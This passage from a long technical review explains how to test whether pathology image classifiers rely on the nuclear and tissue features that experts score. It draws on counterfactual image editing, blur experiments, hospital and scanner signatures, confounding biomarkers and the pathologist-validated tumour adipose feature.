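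One step covers the whole scale for a membrane graded 0 or 1, but only a third of it for chromatin graded 0 to 3, so their effects per step are not directly comparable. To put them on a common scale, the researcher can multiply each effect by the standard deviation of that score among cells with the same diagnosis. Suppose chromatin has an effect of 1 logit per step and a standard deviation of 0.8, while the membrane has an effect of 1.5 logits per step and a standard deviation of 0.4. A typical difference in chromatin then changes the output by 0.8 logits, and a typical difference in the membrane changes it by 0.6. Rater error inflates these standard deviations, so the researcher should first multiply each one by the square root of the score's reliability.

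Edits should both add and remove the feature, because removing it may have no effect if other features can substitute for it. In the earlier example, the network needs only one of three abnormal features. Smoothing the chromatin of a cell with all three leaves the logit unchanged, but adding clumps to a cell with none raises it.

### Editing a single nucleus

The most direct method is to outline the nucleus with software and alter the pixels inside. Stretching a nucleus by 20% in each direction enlarges its area by 44%. It also covers some cytoplasm, raises the nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio and makes the chromatin clumps 20% wider, so the texture looks coarser. Pasting in the altered nucleus may leave a seam that real cells don't have, and the network may respond to that seam. A useful control is to cut out the nucleus and paste it back unchanged, which leaves a similar seam without altering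 any feature.

Some cell features cannot be changed independently. A circle has the shortest perimeter for its area, so a round nucleus cannot grow without a longer perimeter. In *Explainable Pathomics Feature Visualization via Correlation-aware Conditional Feature Editing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave image generators conflicting instructions, such as a new area with the old perimeter. Two of the editing methods they tested barely changed the nucleus. A researcher who didn't check the edited images would see a steady logit and wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use nuclear size.

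One method learns which combinations of 75 shape measurements occur in 28,809 kidney nuclei. To change one feature, it looks for a plausible combination that has the requested value and otherwise stays close to the original nucleus. This produces more natural nuclei, but it can bring back the correlations between features that editing was meant to remove. If large nuclei in the training data also tend to be rounder, the method may round a nucleus while enlarging it. A change in area requires a change in perimeter but not in roundness. Because the method weights each measurement separately, a researcher could allow the changes that geometry requires and penalise the others heavily.

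The program can smooth chromatin by blurring the inside of the nucleus. This roughly preserves the nucleus's average darkness, but it fades the nucleoli and softens the membrane if the blur reaches the rim. Leaving the nucleoli and the few pixels nearest the rim unblurred avoids most of these side effects. Blurring an equal area of cytoplasm shows how much the logit responds to blur in general.

Stain normalisation shifts an image's colours towards those of a reference slide. If this changes the logit, the network is sensitive to stain, but normalisation can also change how dark the nuclei are, and darkness is one of the Paris criteria. To help separate the two effects, a researcher can lighten only the nucleus in one copy of the image and the whole image in another. If the network responds to absolute darkness, both edits will lower the logit. If it responds to how dark the nucleus is relative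 to its surroundings, the logit will change mainly after the first edit, and the network should be less affected when a laboratory stains heavily.

### Blurring images for radiologists and networks

Experts and a network can be tested on the same edited images. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2020) did this with mammograms, using a filter that removes fine detail. Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams and judged whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Each radiologist saw each exam only once, at one of nine blur levels chosen at random, so no one could recognise an exam from a sharper version. Five networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start, classified every exam at every blur level.

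The team fitted one model to the radiologists' answers and another to the networks':

log-odds of "malignant" = *b* + μ + γ + ν

Here *b* is a constant for the type of lesion, μ describes the exam, and ν describes the individual reader or network. γ is the effect of a given amount of blur on that type of lesion. Log-odds and logits are the same units, so γ measures this effect on a common scale for a radiologist's yes-or-no answers and a network's outputs.

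Blur made both the radiologists and the networks less confident and less accurate on microcalcifications, which are tiny white specks of calcium. The radiologists' ability to separate malignant from other cases fell under mild blur and then levelled off, while the networks' fell only under heavy blur. For soft tissue lesions, blur had almost no effect on the radiologists but clearly harmed the networks. Pooling the two types of lesion hid this difference. The soft tissue result depends on only 30 malignant cases.

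Networks may do badly on blurred images because they were trained only on sharp ones. Makino and colleagues therefore trained new networks on blurred images. For microcalcifications, blurring still reduced performance, so it had removed information that the networks needed. For soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated the classes about as well as networks trained and tested on sharp images.

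Makino and colleagues conclude that the original networks relied on spurious detail in soft tissue lesions. Their results show that the detail is unnecessary, but the rest of the conclusion is less certain, because the unfamiliar blur may have disrupted the networks. Seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas harmed the networks about as much as blurring the whole image. The networks may have been using detail far from the lesion, but general disruption could produce the same result. Even if they were using such detail, it may not be spurious, since detail that radiologists ignore can be a real sign of disease.

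The blurring design could be used to study cell features if pathologists graded the features in each blurred image as well as diagnosing it. Their grades might show that a certain amount of blur removes chromatin texture but leaves the nuclear outline readable. If the pathologists' or the network's diagnosis changed at that level of blur, this would suggest that it depended on chromatin or other fine detail rather than the outline.

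### Synthetic thyroid tumours

An image generator can create an entirely new tissue image instead of altering an existing one. In a generative adversarial network, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Training continues until the generated images are hard to distinguish from real ones. *Deep learning generates synthetic cancer histology for explainability and education* (Dolezal, Wolk and colleagues, 2023) used such a generator to study a thyroid classifier similar to the group's earlier model of BRAF-like and RAS-like gene activity.

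The classifier and the generator were both trained on 369 slides. The classifier had an AUC of 0.97 on 134 tumours from another source (76 BRAF-like papillary carcinomas and 58 RAS-like NIFTPs). The generator takes a class label and a seed, which is a list of random numbers that sets the image's broad layout. Using the same seed with each label produces two versions of roughly the same tissue. Changing the mix of labels in small steps produces a gradual transition between the two versions, and the classifier's output changed smoothly along it.

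The BRAF-like versions had larger nuclei with clearer chromatin and more irregular membranes, as expected from the nuclear scoring schemes. But they also had longer follicles, papillae, darker colloid (the protein that fills the follicles) and more scarring. As in the group's earlier study, nuclei and follicles changed together, so the pairs do not show which feature changed the output.

The generator also learned from the class labels rather than from the classifier, so its images show how the two classes differ in the training slides. The team used the classifier only afterwards, to select pairs of images. Of 1,000 seeds, 41.2% produced a pair in which the classifier strongly assigned each image to its intended class. When the team repeated the selection using classifiers with other network designs, about 90% of the pairs those classifiers selected were also selected by the original. Either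 all these classifiers rely on similar features, or the paired images differ in so many ways that almost any accurate classifier would tell them apart.

Passing the BRAF-like label to only some of the generator's layers came closer to isolating features. In one example, changing layers 4 to 6 made the follicles smaller and less varied but did not move the classifier's output towards BRAF-like. Changing layers 7 to 9 slightly increased chromatin clearing and moved the output towards BRAF-like, but it also made the image pinker. Stain normalisation should have removed some of this colour change before the image reached the classifier, but perhaps not all of it.

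People also saw more detail in the generated images than the classifier did. The generator produced images 512 pixels wide, but the classifier received the same width of tissue at 299 pixels, so some of the nuclear detail never reached it.

Synthetic pairs can still reveal possible shortcuts. In the same study, some pairs for a lung cancer classifier contained no tumour. The two versions differed in the amount of dead tissue, or one had an orange tint, yet the classifier strongly assigned them to different cancers.

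### Diffusion models

Since then, many researchers have moved to diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into an image by removing it in small steps. *DiffEx* (2025), for example, applies them to cell images to find the variations that affect a classifier. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) edits images of real tissue. Its method, MoPaDi, summarises an image as 512 numbers, shifts them in the direction that raises the classifier's logit for another class, and generates an image from the result. It also keeps a noise version of the original image, which helps preserve details unrelated to the edit.

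The direction of the edit comes from the classifier, so a change in its output is expected. The changes in the image are more informative. When the team shifted images of colon cancer towards normal lining, several features again changed together. Raters saw less nuclear abnormality, less disorganised growth and less dead debris, and mucus-producing cells appeared.

MoPaDi does separate stain from structure. For each pair, the team makes two hybrids, one with the original structure and the new stain, and one with the new structure and the original stain. With *z* for the logit, the share due to stain is:

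stain share = ½ × ((*z*(new stain only) − *z*(original)) + (*z*(both new) − *z*(new structure only)))

The share due to structure is calculated the same way, and the two shares add up to the total change. Suppose the logit is −2 for the original image, −1 with only the new stain, 0.5 with only the new structure and 2 with both. The new stain raises the logit by 1 with the original structure and by 1.5 with the new structure, so its share is the average, 1.25, and structure accounts for the other 2.75. For a classifier that predicts a DNA repair defect in colorectal cancer, Žigutytė and colleagues found that structure caused most of the change. They warn that the split is approximate because software cannot separate stain from structure perfectly.

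*SCALE* starts from a visual pattern associated with the target class, rather than the classifier's gradient, and adds it to more and more of a slide. For one prostate classifier, editing about 1% of the tissue was enough to change the prediction from growth pattern 4 to pattern 5. A head and neck cancer classifier predicted that a virus-negative tumour was virus-positive only after half the tissue was edited. In a kidney example, a 40% edit raised the probability of cancer from 0.021 to 0.999. Strengthening the edit further made the pattern much more pronounced but barely changed the probability, so logits would be needed to tell whether the network was still responding. The method edits tiles 128 micrometres wide, which can each hold many cells, and cannot yet target a single nucleus.

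*CPathOGen* (Singhal and Rai, 2026) comes closest to changing one named feature at a time. Its generator, trained on 1.4 million tiles of breast cancer tissue, has separate controls for the positions of cells, the size and shape of nuclei, and colour. It creates a baseline image and an edited one from the same noise. Both are synthetic, so traces of the generator should be similar in each and largely cancel out when the images are compared.

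They tested classifiers for four molecular subtypes of breast cancer, built on three pretrained networks. The table shows how much probability moved between subtypes on average, where 0.10 means ten percentage points:

| Edit | ResNet-50 | CTransPath | UNI2-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger or smaller nuclei | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.260 |
| More or less irregular nuclei | 0.176 | 0.185 | 0.232 |
| More or fewer immune cells | 0.167 | 0.199 | 0.257 |
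| Immune cells moved away from tumour cells | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.158 |
| Stain brightness | 0.169 | 0.218 | 0.246 |
| Rotation of the image | 0.120 | 0.085 | 0.109 |

Singhal and Rai report that all three classifiers responded more, on average, to the four biological edits than to the two irrelevant ones, rotation and stain brightness. This holds only because rotation lowers the average for the irrelevant edits. The average biological edit had 0.92 times the effect of changing stain brightness for ResNet-50 and UNI2-h, and 0.79 times for CTransPath. The measure also ignores the direction of each change, whereas signed changes in logit would show whether larger nuclei moved the output towards a more aggressive subtype.

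The study checks its images better than most. Three programs measured the nuclei after each edit, and nuclear size almost always changed in the requested order. For solidity, a measure of how smooth the outline is, the typical rank correlation between request and result was 0.9 with two programs but only 0.5 with the third. These checks don't show whether other features also changed. For instance, enlarging nuclei without moving their centres also crowds them. Singhal and Rai acknowledge that properties outside their controls may change, and they leave validation by experts to future work.

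### Having pathologists rescore the edited images

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) points out that generated tissue may contain artefacts or impossible nuclei. Even a realistic edit may alter the wrong feature. To check for both problems, pathologists should grade every feature in the edited images without knowing which images are edited or which feature the researcher meant to change. The originals and the control edits should be shuffled into the same set, with the versions of each cell spread over separate sessions.

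Published studies have used less demanding expert checks. For *SCALE*, six blinded pathologists reviewed 30 cases, two per case, and chose the edited image as closer to the target class than the original in 58 of 60 comparisons (96.7%). This confirms that the edits worked as a whole, but edits that changed several features could pass this test as easily as edits that changed one. MoPaDi's raters ticked individual features on a checklist, but they saw each sequence in order, from original to final image, and could have guessed what was supposed to change. For the colon images, a feature also counts as present in the published summary if any one of four raters ticked it.

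An invented example shows what full rescoring adds. A researcher takes 60 malignant urine cells, each from a different patient, and makes three edited versions of every cell. In the control version, the program cuts out the nucleus and puts it back unchanged. Blinded pathologists grade chromatin and membrane from 0 to 3. The average changes from the original are:

| Edit | Chromatin score | Membrane score | Logit |
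|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus put back unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Chromatin smoothed | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| Membrane smoothed | 0.0 | −1.0 | −2.2 |

Cutting and pasting alone lowers the logit by 0.2. Subtracting this leaves a change of −1.2 for the chromatin edit and −2.0 for the membrane edit. The membrane edit moved only the membrane score, so the membrane's effect is 2.0 logits per step. The chromatin edit unintentionally smoothed the membrane by half a step, which accounts for −0.5 × 2.0 = −1.0 of its change. The remaining −0.2 is due to chromatin, an effect of 0.2 / 1.5 = 0.13 logits per step. Without the control or the membrane scores, the estimate would have been 1.4 / 1.5 = 0.93. If the logit changes vary between cells with a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of each average is 1.2 / √60 = 0.15, so the result is compatible with no reliance on chromatin.

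This calculation assumes that the two effects are additive. The researcher can test this by smoothing both features in the same cell and checking whether the logit falls by the sum of the separate effects.

Random rater error weakens a correlation however many cells are graded, but it averages out when calculating the mean change in grade after an edit. If one rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two grades has an error of about 1.0, and the average difference over 60 cells has an error of only 0.13. The limits of the grading scale are a bigger problem. A cell that already has the top chromatin score of 3 cannot score higher after an edit that adds clumps, so the measured change would be too small and the estimated effect on the output per grade step would be too large.

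Rescoring also detects changes only in the features that the pathologists grade. If smoothing the chromatin had faded the nucleoli and nobody had scored them, their effect on the output would be attributed to chromatin. Repeating the test with a different kind of edit helps, because its side effects will differ. For example, the researcher could replace the chromatin with texture from a benign cell and leave the nucleoli in place. If smoothing lowers the logit and the replacement doesn't, even though both lower the chromatin score equally, the network is probably responding to a side effect of the smoothing.

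## What follows if the classifier uses features that experts do not score?

If an accurate classifier's logit barely changes when a researcher edits the features that experts score, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, such as one laboratory's stain, or on a real sign of disease that the scoring scheme leaves out. The test may also have failed to detect that the classifier does rely on the scored features.

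Checking the test first makes sense because it takes the least work. Unreliable scores, a narrow range of grades or an edit that barely changed the cell can each hide a classifier's reliance on a feature that experts score. A program that outputs the area of the nucleus is a useful positive control, because it relies on nuclear size by construction. If the scores and edited images don't reveal that reliance, a negative result for a neural network is weak evidence that it ignores nuclear size.

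Other evidence helps to separate the three explanations:

| Evidence | Shortcut | Disease feature missing from the scheme | Failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at new hospitals | Usually falls, unless the cue is there too | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| Suspected technical cue removed from the image | Logit changes | Logit stays about the same | Logit stays about the same |
| Output's relation to genes or survival at a new hospital, with expert scores held fixed | Disappears | Remains | Disappears once the scores are accurate |
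| Experts examine the images behind the unexplained outputs | They see an artefact or nothing | They can learn to score a new feature | They recognise features already on the list |

These patterns do not always hold. Accuracy can also fall because the new hospital's patients are different, and experts may fail to see a real feature. They may also have used the feature for years without listing it, as the cytologists in Tokyo did with navicular cells.

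### Planted artefacts and hospital signatures

*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (Hägele, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) used relevance propagation to study three faults in training data. In one data set of 2,116 breast tissue patches, each patch's label depended only on the cell at its centre. The network learned to focus on the centre and sometimes missed cancer elsewhere. Training on random crops reduced this bias and raised the AUC by 5%.

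For the second fault, the team replaced a 5-by-5-pixel square in the corner of every cancer patch with a single colour similar to the stain. The square covered 0.06% of the patch, but the network reached 100% accuracy and its heat maps marked the corner. For the third fault, they left dead tissue out of a melanoma training set. The network then treated about half of the dead areas in five test images as evidence of cancer.

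The heat maps revealed all three faults, but the team already knew what to look for. Each fault also had a definite location, whereas a difference in stain covers the whole image.

Slides carry traces of the hospital they came from. The Cancer Genome Atlas, or TCGA, is a public archive of tumour slides from many hospitals, and researchers often train networks on it. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which hospital had submitted a slide. Across six cancers, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. Stain normalisation lowered it, but it stayed above 0.85 with every method they tried. So if normalising the stain doesn't change a classifier's output, that is only weak evidence that the laboratory has no influence.

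A hospital signature becomes a shortcut when the hospitals' patients differ. In the breast cancer slides, for example, ancestry, hormone receptors and survival all varied between hospitals. Howard and colleagues measured the effect by training and testing networks in two ways. In the standard way, slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and the test set. In the other, all of a hospital's slides stayed on the same side of the split. Some of the AUCs changed considerably:

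| Label to predict | Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Mucinous type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK fusion | Lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression | Lung squamous cell | 0.589 | 0.485 |

The average fall over 58 labels was 0.069. Networks could predict 56 of the labels when the hospitals were mixed, but 20 of those were no longer predictable when the hospitals were kept separate. Separating the hospitals hardly affected predictions of features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade and the difference between ductal and lobular breast cancer. It also hardly affected predictions of several mutations that pathologists don't score, including TP53 in breast cancer and BRAF in colorectal cancer. A network that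 predicts something experts can't score is therefore not necessarily using a shortcut.

A fall in AUC doesn't prove that the classifier used a shortcut either. Howard and colleagues point out that keeping hospitals apart can remove a real biological relation if it exists at only one of them. Some of the mutations were also rare, which made their AUCs noisy.

A network's activations can contain information about which hospital a slide came from, even if the network was never trained on slides. *Biased data, biased AI* tested whether activations could identify the source of 8,579 TCGA slides from more than 140 institutions. Activations from a network trained on non-medical objects gave 70% accuracy, and those from a network trained to classify cancers in TCGA gave over 86%. Cancer type may explain part of the difference. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves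 robustness and downstream performance* (2026), each TCGA site code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so recognising the cancer narrows down the possible sites.

### Networks that look beyond the cell

Cropping an image around one cell doesn't guarantee that the network will use that cell. Gopalakrishnan, Ma and Xie (2024), in *Grad-CAMO*, photographed liver cells that had received a drug at one of five doses or none at all. They trained a network to name the dose from a three-dimensional crop centred on a single cell, and it was right for 85% of the test cells. They then calculated how much of each Grad-CAM heat map lay on that cell:

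Grad-CAMO score = (heat inside the cell's outline) / (total heat in the crop)

The average score was 0.26, and only 30% of the cells scored above 0.25. Some maps marked a neighbouring cell, and others marked background where people could see nothing relevant.

The scores need a baseline, because a map spread evenly over the crop would score the fraction of the crop that the cell fills. The classifier's use of a neighbouring cell is partly justified, because all the cells in a well received the same dose. A neighbour is therefore good evidence of the dose, but it gives no information about the central cell's condition.

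It would be more worrying if the classifier used the background, because each dose occupied one row of the plate, with one well for training and the next for testing. Anything that varied by row could therefore predict the dose in both wells, and the 85% accuracy does not rule this out. To test this directly, the researcher could replace everything outside the cell's outline with a neutral fill and measure the change in the logit. Since the fill itself may affect the logit, the researcher should also try pasting in the background from a cell with a different dose.

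### Scanner and hospital effects in foundation models

Large training sets have not removed the hospital signature. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten foundation models by looking at which images had similar activations. Its measure is:

robustness index = (nearest neighbours of the same tissue class) / (nearest neighbours from the same medical centre)

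The sums run over all images. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025), for example, uses the 25 nearest neighbours of each image. A value above 1 is supposed to mean that biology outweighs the centre, but whether it does depends on the data. With two equally common classes and ten equally common centres, neighbours chosen at random would give an index of (1/2) / (1/10) = 5.

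Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, had an index above 1, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). For nine of the ten, a simple prediction from the activations identified the correct centre 93% to 99% of the time. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 centres, and found that none of the models was fully robust. Their scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and are not directly comparable with the earlier index. Models with more training data tended to do better (correlation 0.692).

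These results show that the models encode the centre, but not that a classifier built on them relies on it. Two other findings come closer to showing reliance. In the study of ten models, classifiers' mistakes about cancer type could be traced to images of other cancers from the same centre. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, compared images of the same tissue from different scanners and found that the models still showed scanner bias. Because the tissue is the same, only the scanning can explain a difference.

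It would be useful for a study of cell features to also rescan the same slides on a second scanner. If the second scanner changes the logit by 0.2 on average and smoothing the membrane changes it by 2, the scanner is a minor influence. If both change it by 2, the scanner matters as much as the change to the membrane. The changes for individual cells matter as well as the average. A scanner that raises every logit equally doesn't change how the cells rank, but it can still push benign cells over the threshold for a positive result.

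Several groups are trying to reduce this sensitivity through training. Carloni and colleagues add a term to the training loss, while *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses matched patches of the same tissue under several stains and scanners. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten models. Kömen and colleagues found that choosing more robust models and correcting their activations considerably reduced the diagnostic errors this sensitivity causes but did not eliminate them.

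### Real biology in the wrong role

Some cues are real features of the tissue that tend to occur alongside what the classifier is supposed to detect. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues studied networks that predict mutations and other molecular markers from ordinary slides. Markers often occur together, or with a high tumour grade, so a network can predict one marker by recognising another, or by recognising the grade. The study covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* (2026). The networks' accuracy varied substantially with the status of the related markers and clinical features.

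Tumour grade is related to the disease, so relying on it is different from relying on a scanner's colour cast. A network that relies on grade may also work at new hospitals, because high-grade tumours carry the same mutations more often there too. But it will tend to fail on low-grade tumours with the mutation and high-grade tumours without it, and a molecular test adds the most information for patients with these tumours. Testing the network separately on low-grade and high-grade tumours would reveal the problem, as would comparing it with a simple model that receives only the grade and other routine information.

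For a cell classifier, this means the researcher has to show good results elsewhere and an association with outcome, and also hold the known features fixed, as in the third row of the table above.

### A feature that pathologists learned from a network

The best example of a useful feature missing from the experts' list comes from the network that Wulczyn and colleagues built to predict colorectal cancer survival. In *Learning from deep learning*, Wulczyn and Liu (2023) recall that one group of similar-looking patches stood out for its high average risk score and distinctive appearance. The patches showed intermediate- or high-grade tumour cells close to fat cells, and the team named this the tumour adipose feature (TAF).

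L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, then tested whether people could use TAF. Two pathologists studied example patches and practised on archived cases. They then independently scored 258 consecutive patients with stage II or III colon cancer from a hospital in Monza, Italy, without knowing the outcomes. They rated TAF as absent, in one place (unifocal), in several (multifocal) or widespread.

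The pathologists chose the same one of the four grades in 72% of cases. On whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%, with a kappa of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.80). They resolved their disagreements together before the survival analysis, which used hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients die at twice the rate of the comparison group at any given time. After adjustment for tumour stage, the results were:

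| TAF score | Compared with | Death from any cause | Death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifocal or widespread | Absent or unifocal | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Unifocal | Absent | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | Absent | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | Absent | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Only widespread TAF was clearly associated with survival. Within six years, 40 of the 63 patients with widespread TAF had died (63%), compared with 71 of the other 195 (36%). The hazard ratio for death from any cause was still 1.79 after further adjustment for age, sex, grade, tumour location and other variables.

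This design deals with the shortcut explanation unusually well. The pathologists scored glass slides at a microscope, so a scanner's signature could not have produced the result, and the patients came from a different hospital and country than those in the original study. The evidence is still modest because it comes from one hospital and two pathologists who had practised together, and only 36 patients died of colorectal cancer. The team also planned to analyse the results by amount of TAF after seeing pilot data from 200 cases, so the focus on widespread TAF may partly reflect those data.

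The study shows more about the disease than about the network. The network gave high risk scores to patches with TAF, but nobody removed the fat from an image to see whether the score fell. TAF is also an arrangement of tissue, so a network given only single cropped cells could not use it.

### Should a classifier have to use expert features?

The main argument for requiring familiar features is that people can check them. If a network labels a membrane irregular and the pathologist sees a smooth one, the pathologist can overrule the network for that patient. Pathologists can't check an unnamed feature this way, so its errors may become visible only in statistics from many patients. Hägele and colleagues suggest that visual explanations could speed up the approval of medical products because outside reviewers could easily validate the network.

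*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* shows how established knowledge can expose a likely error. Its networks classified most patches from mucinous tumours, a rarer type of breast cancer, as negative for hormone receptors, although earlier studies had found these tumours to be mostly positive. The paper suggests that the networks may have had too few mucinous tumours to learn from, or that the receptor staining varied in those patches.

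Features familiar to experts make review easier only if the network relies on them. A network that matches experts can also reproduce their mistakes, such as the Taiwanese cytologists' shared overestimate of one cell's nucleus-to-cytoplasm ratio.

The case against requiring classifiers to use only features that experts score is that it would discard information about patients. Restricting the colorectal network to the nine standard clinical and pathological variables would have prevented the discovery of TAF. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* reviews 110 studies and concludes that ordinary slides contain molecular information that networks can extract. People are also bad at noticing which features their lists omit. The breast cancer paper warns of a human bias towards "seeing" and describing only what is already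 known.

However, a shortcut also looks like extra information in the data used for development. Howard and colleagues could no longer predict 20 labels once they separated the hospitals, though those predictions had also looked like discoveries. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues value learned features because these can describe appearances that hand-designed measurements miss, but their own network used the background. The normal-looking cells marked on the bone marrow network's maps could likewise be either a shortcut or extra information.

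A blanket requirement seems too strict, since it would exclude features like TAF. But an unfamiliar feature should have to pass more tests than a familiar one, because no pathologist can catch its errors case by case. TAF also suggests that the two positions conflict less than they appear to, since pathologists could check it once they had learned to score it.

### Before clinical use

A mismatch should delay clinical use until the developer has found a likely explanation. After checking the test itself, the developer can rescan some slides and evaluate the classifier at hospitals that contributed no training data. Each of those hospitals should supply both benign and malignant cases, so that the classifier can't score well by recognising the hospital.

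If the classifier passes, the next step is to look for the unknown feature. The developer can regress the logit on the expert scores and pick pairs of cells that have the same diagnosis and scores but very different logits. Pathologists who don't know which cell had the higher logit then describe the differences. If they find a candidate, other pathologists can learn to score it and test it on new patients, as happened with TAF.

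Sometimes nobody will be able to name the feature. A classifier that stays accurate in tests across hospitals, scanners and subgroups may still be useful, but its safety then depends on those tests remaining valid. A hospital that changes its stain or scanner would have to repeat them. A pathologist should also continue to make the diagnosis independently.

Reporting guidelines cover only part of this. L'Imperio and colleagues followed TRIPOD, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models. The review of 110 studies used its AI version, TRIPOD+AI, to rate transparency and PROBAST to rate methods. Good ratings mean that a study was well designed and clearly reported, but they are not evidence that the network relies on any particular cell feature. Researchers have proposed more specific checks. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting how the outcome varies between hospitals and,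 where it varies, never training and testing on data from the same hospitals. According to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, Kömen and colleagues hope that robustness tests will become a routine step before clinical use. A developer seeking approval would still need to check the regulator's current guidance for what it requires.
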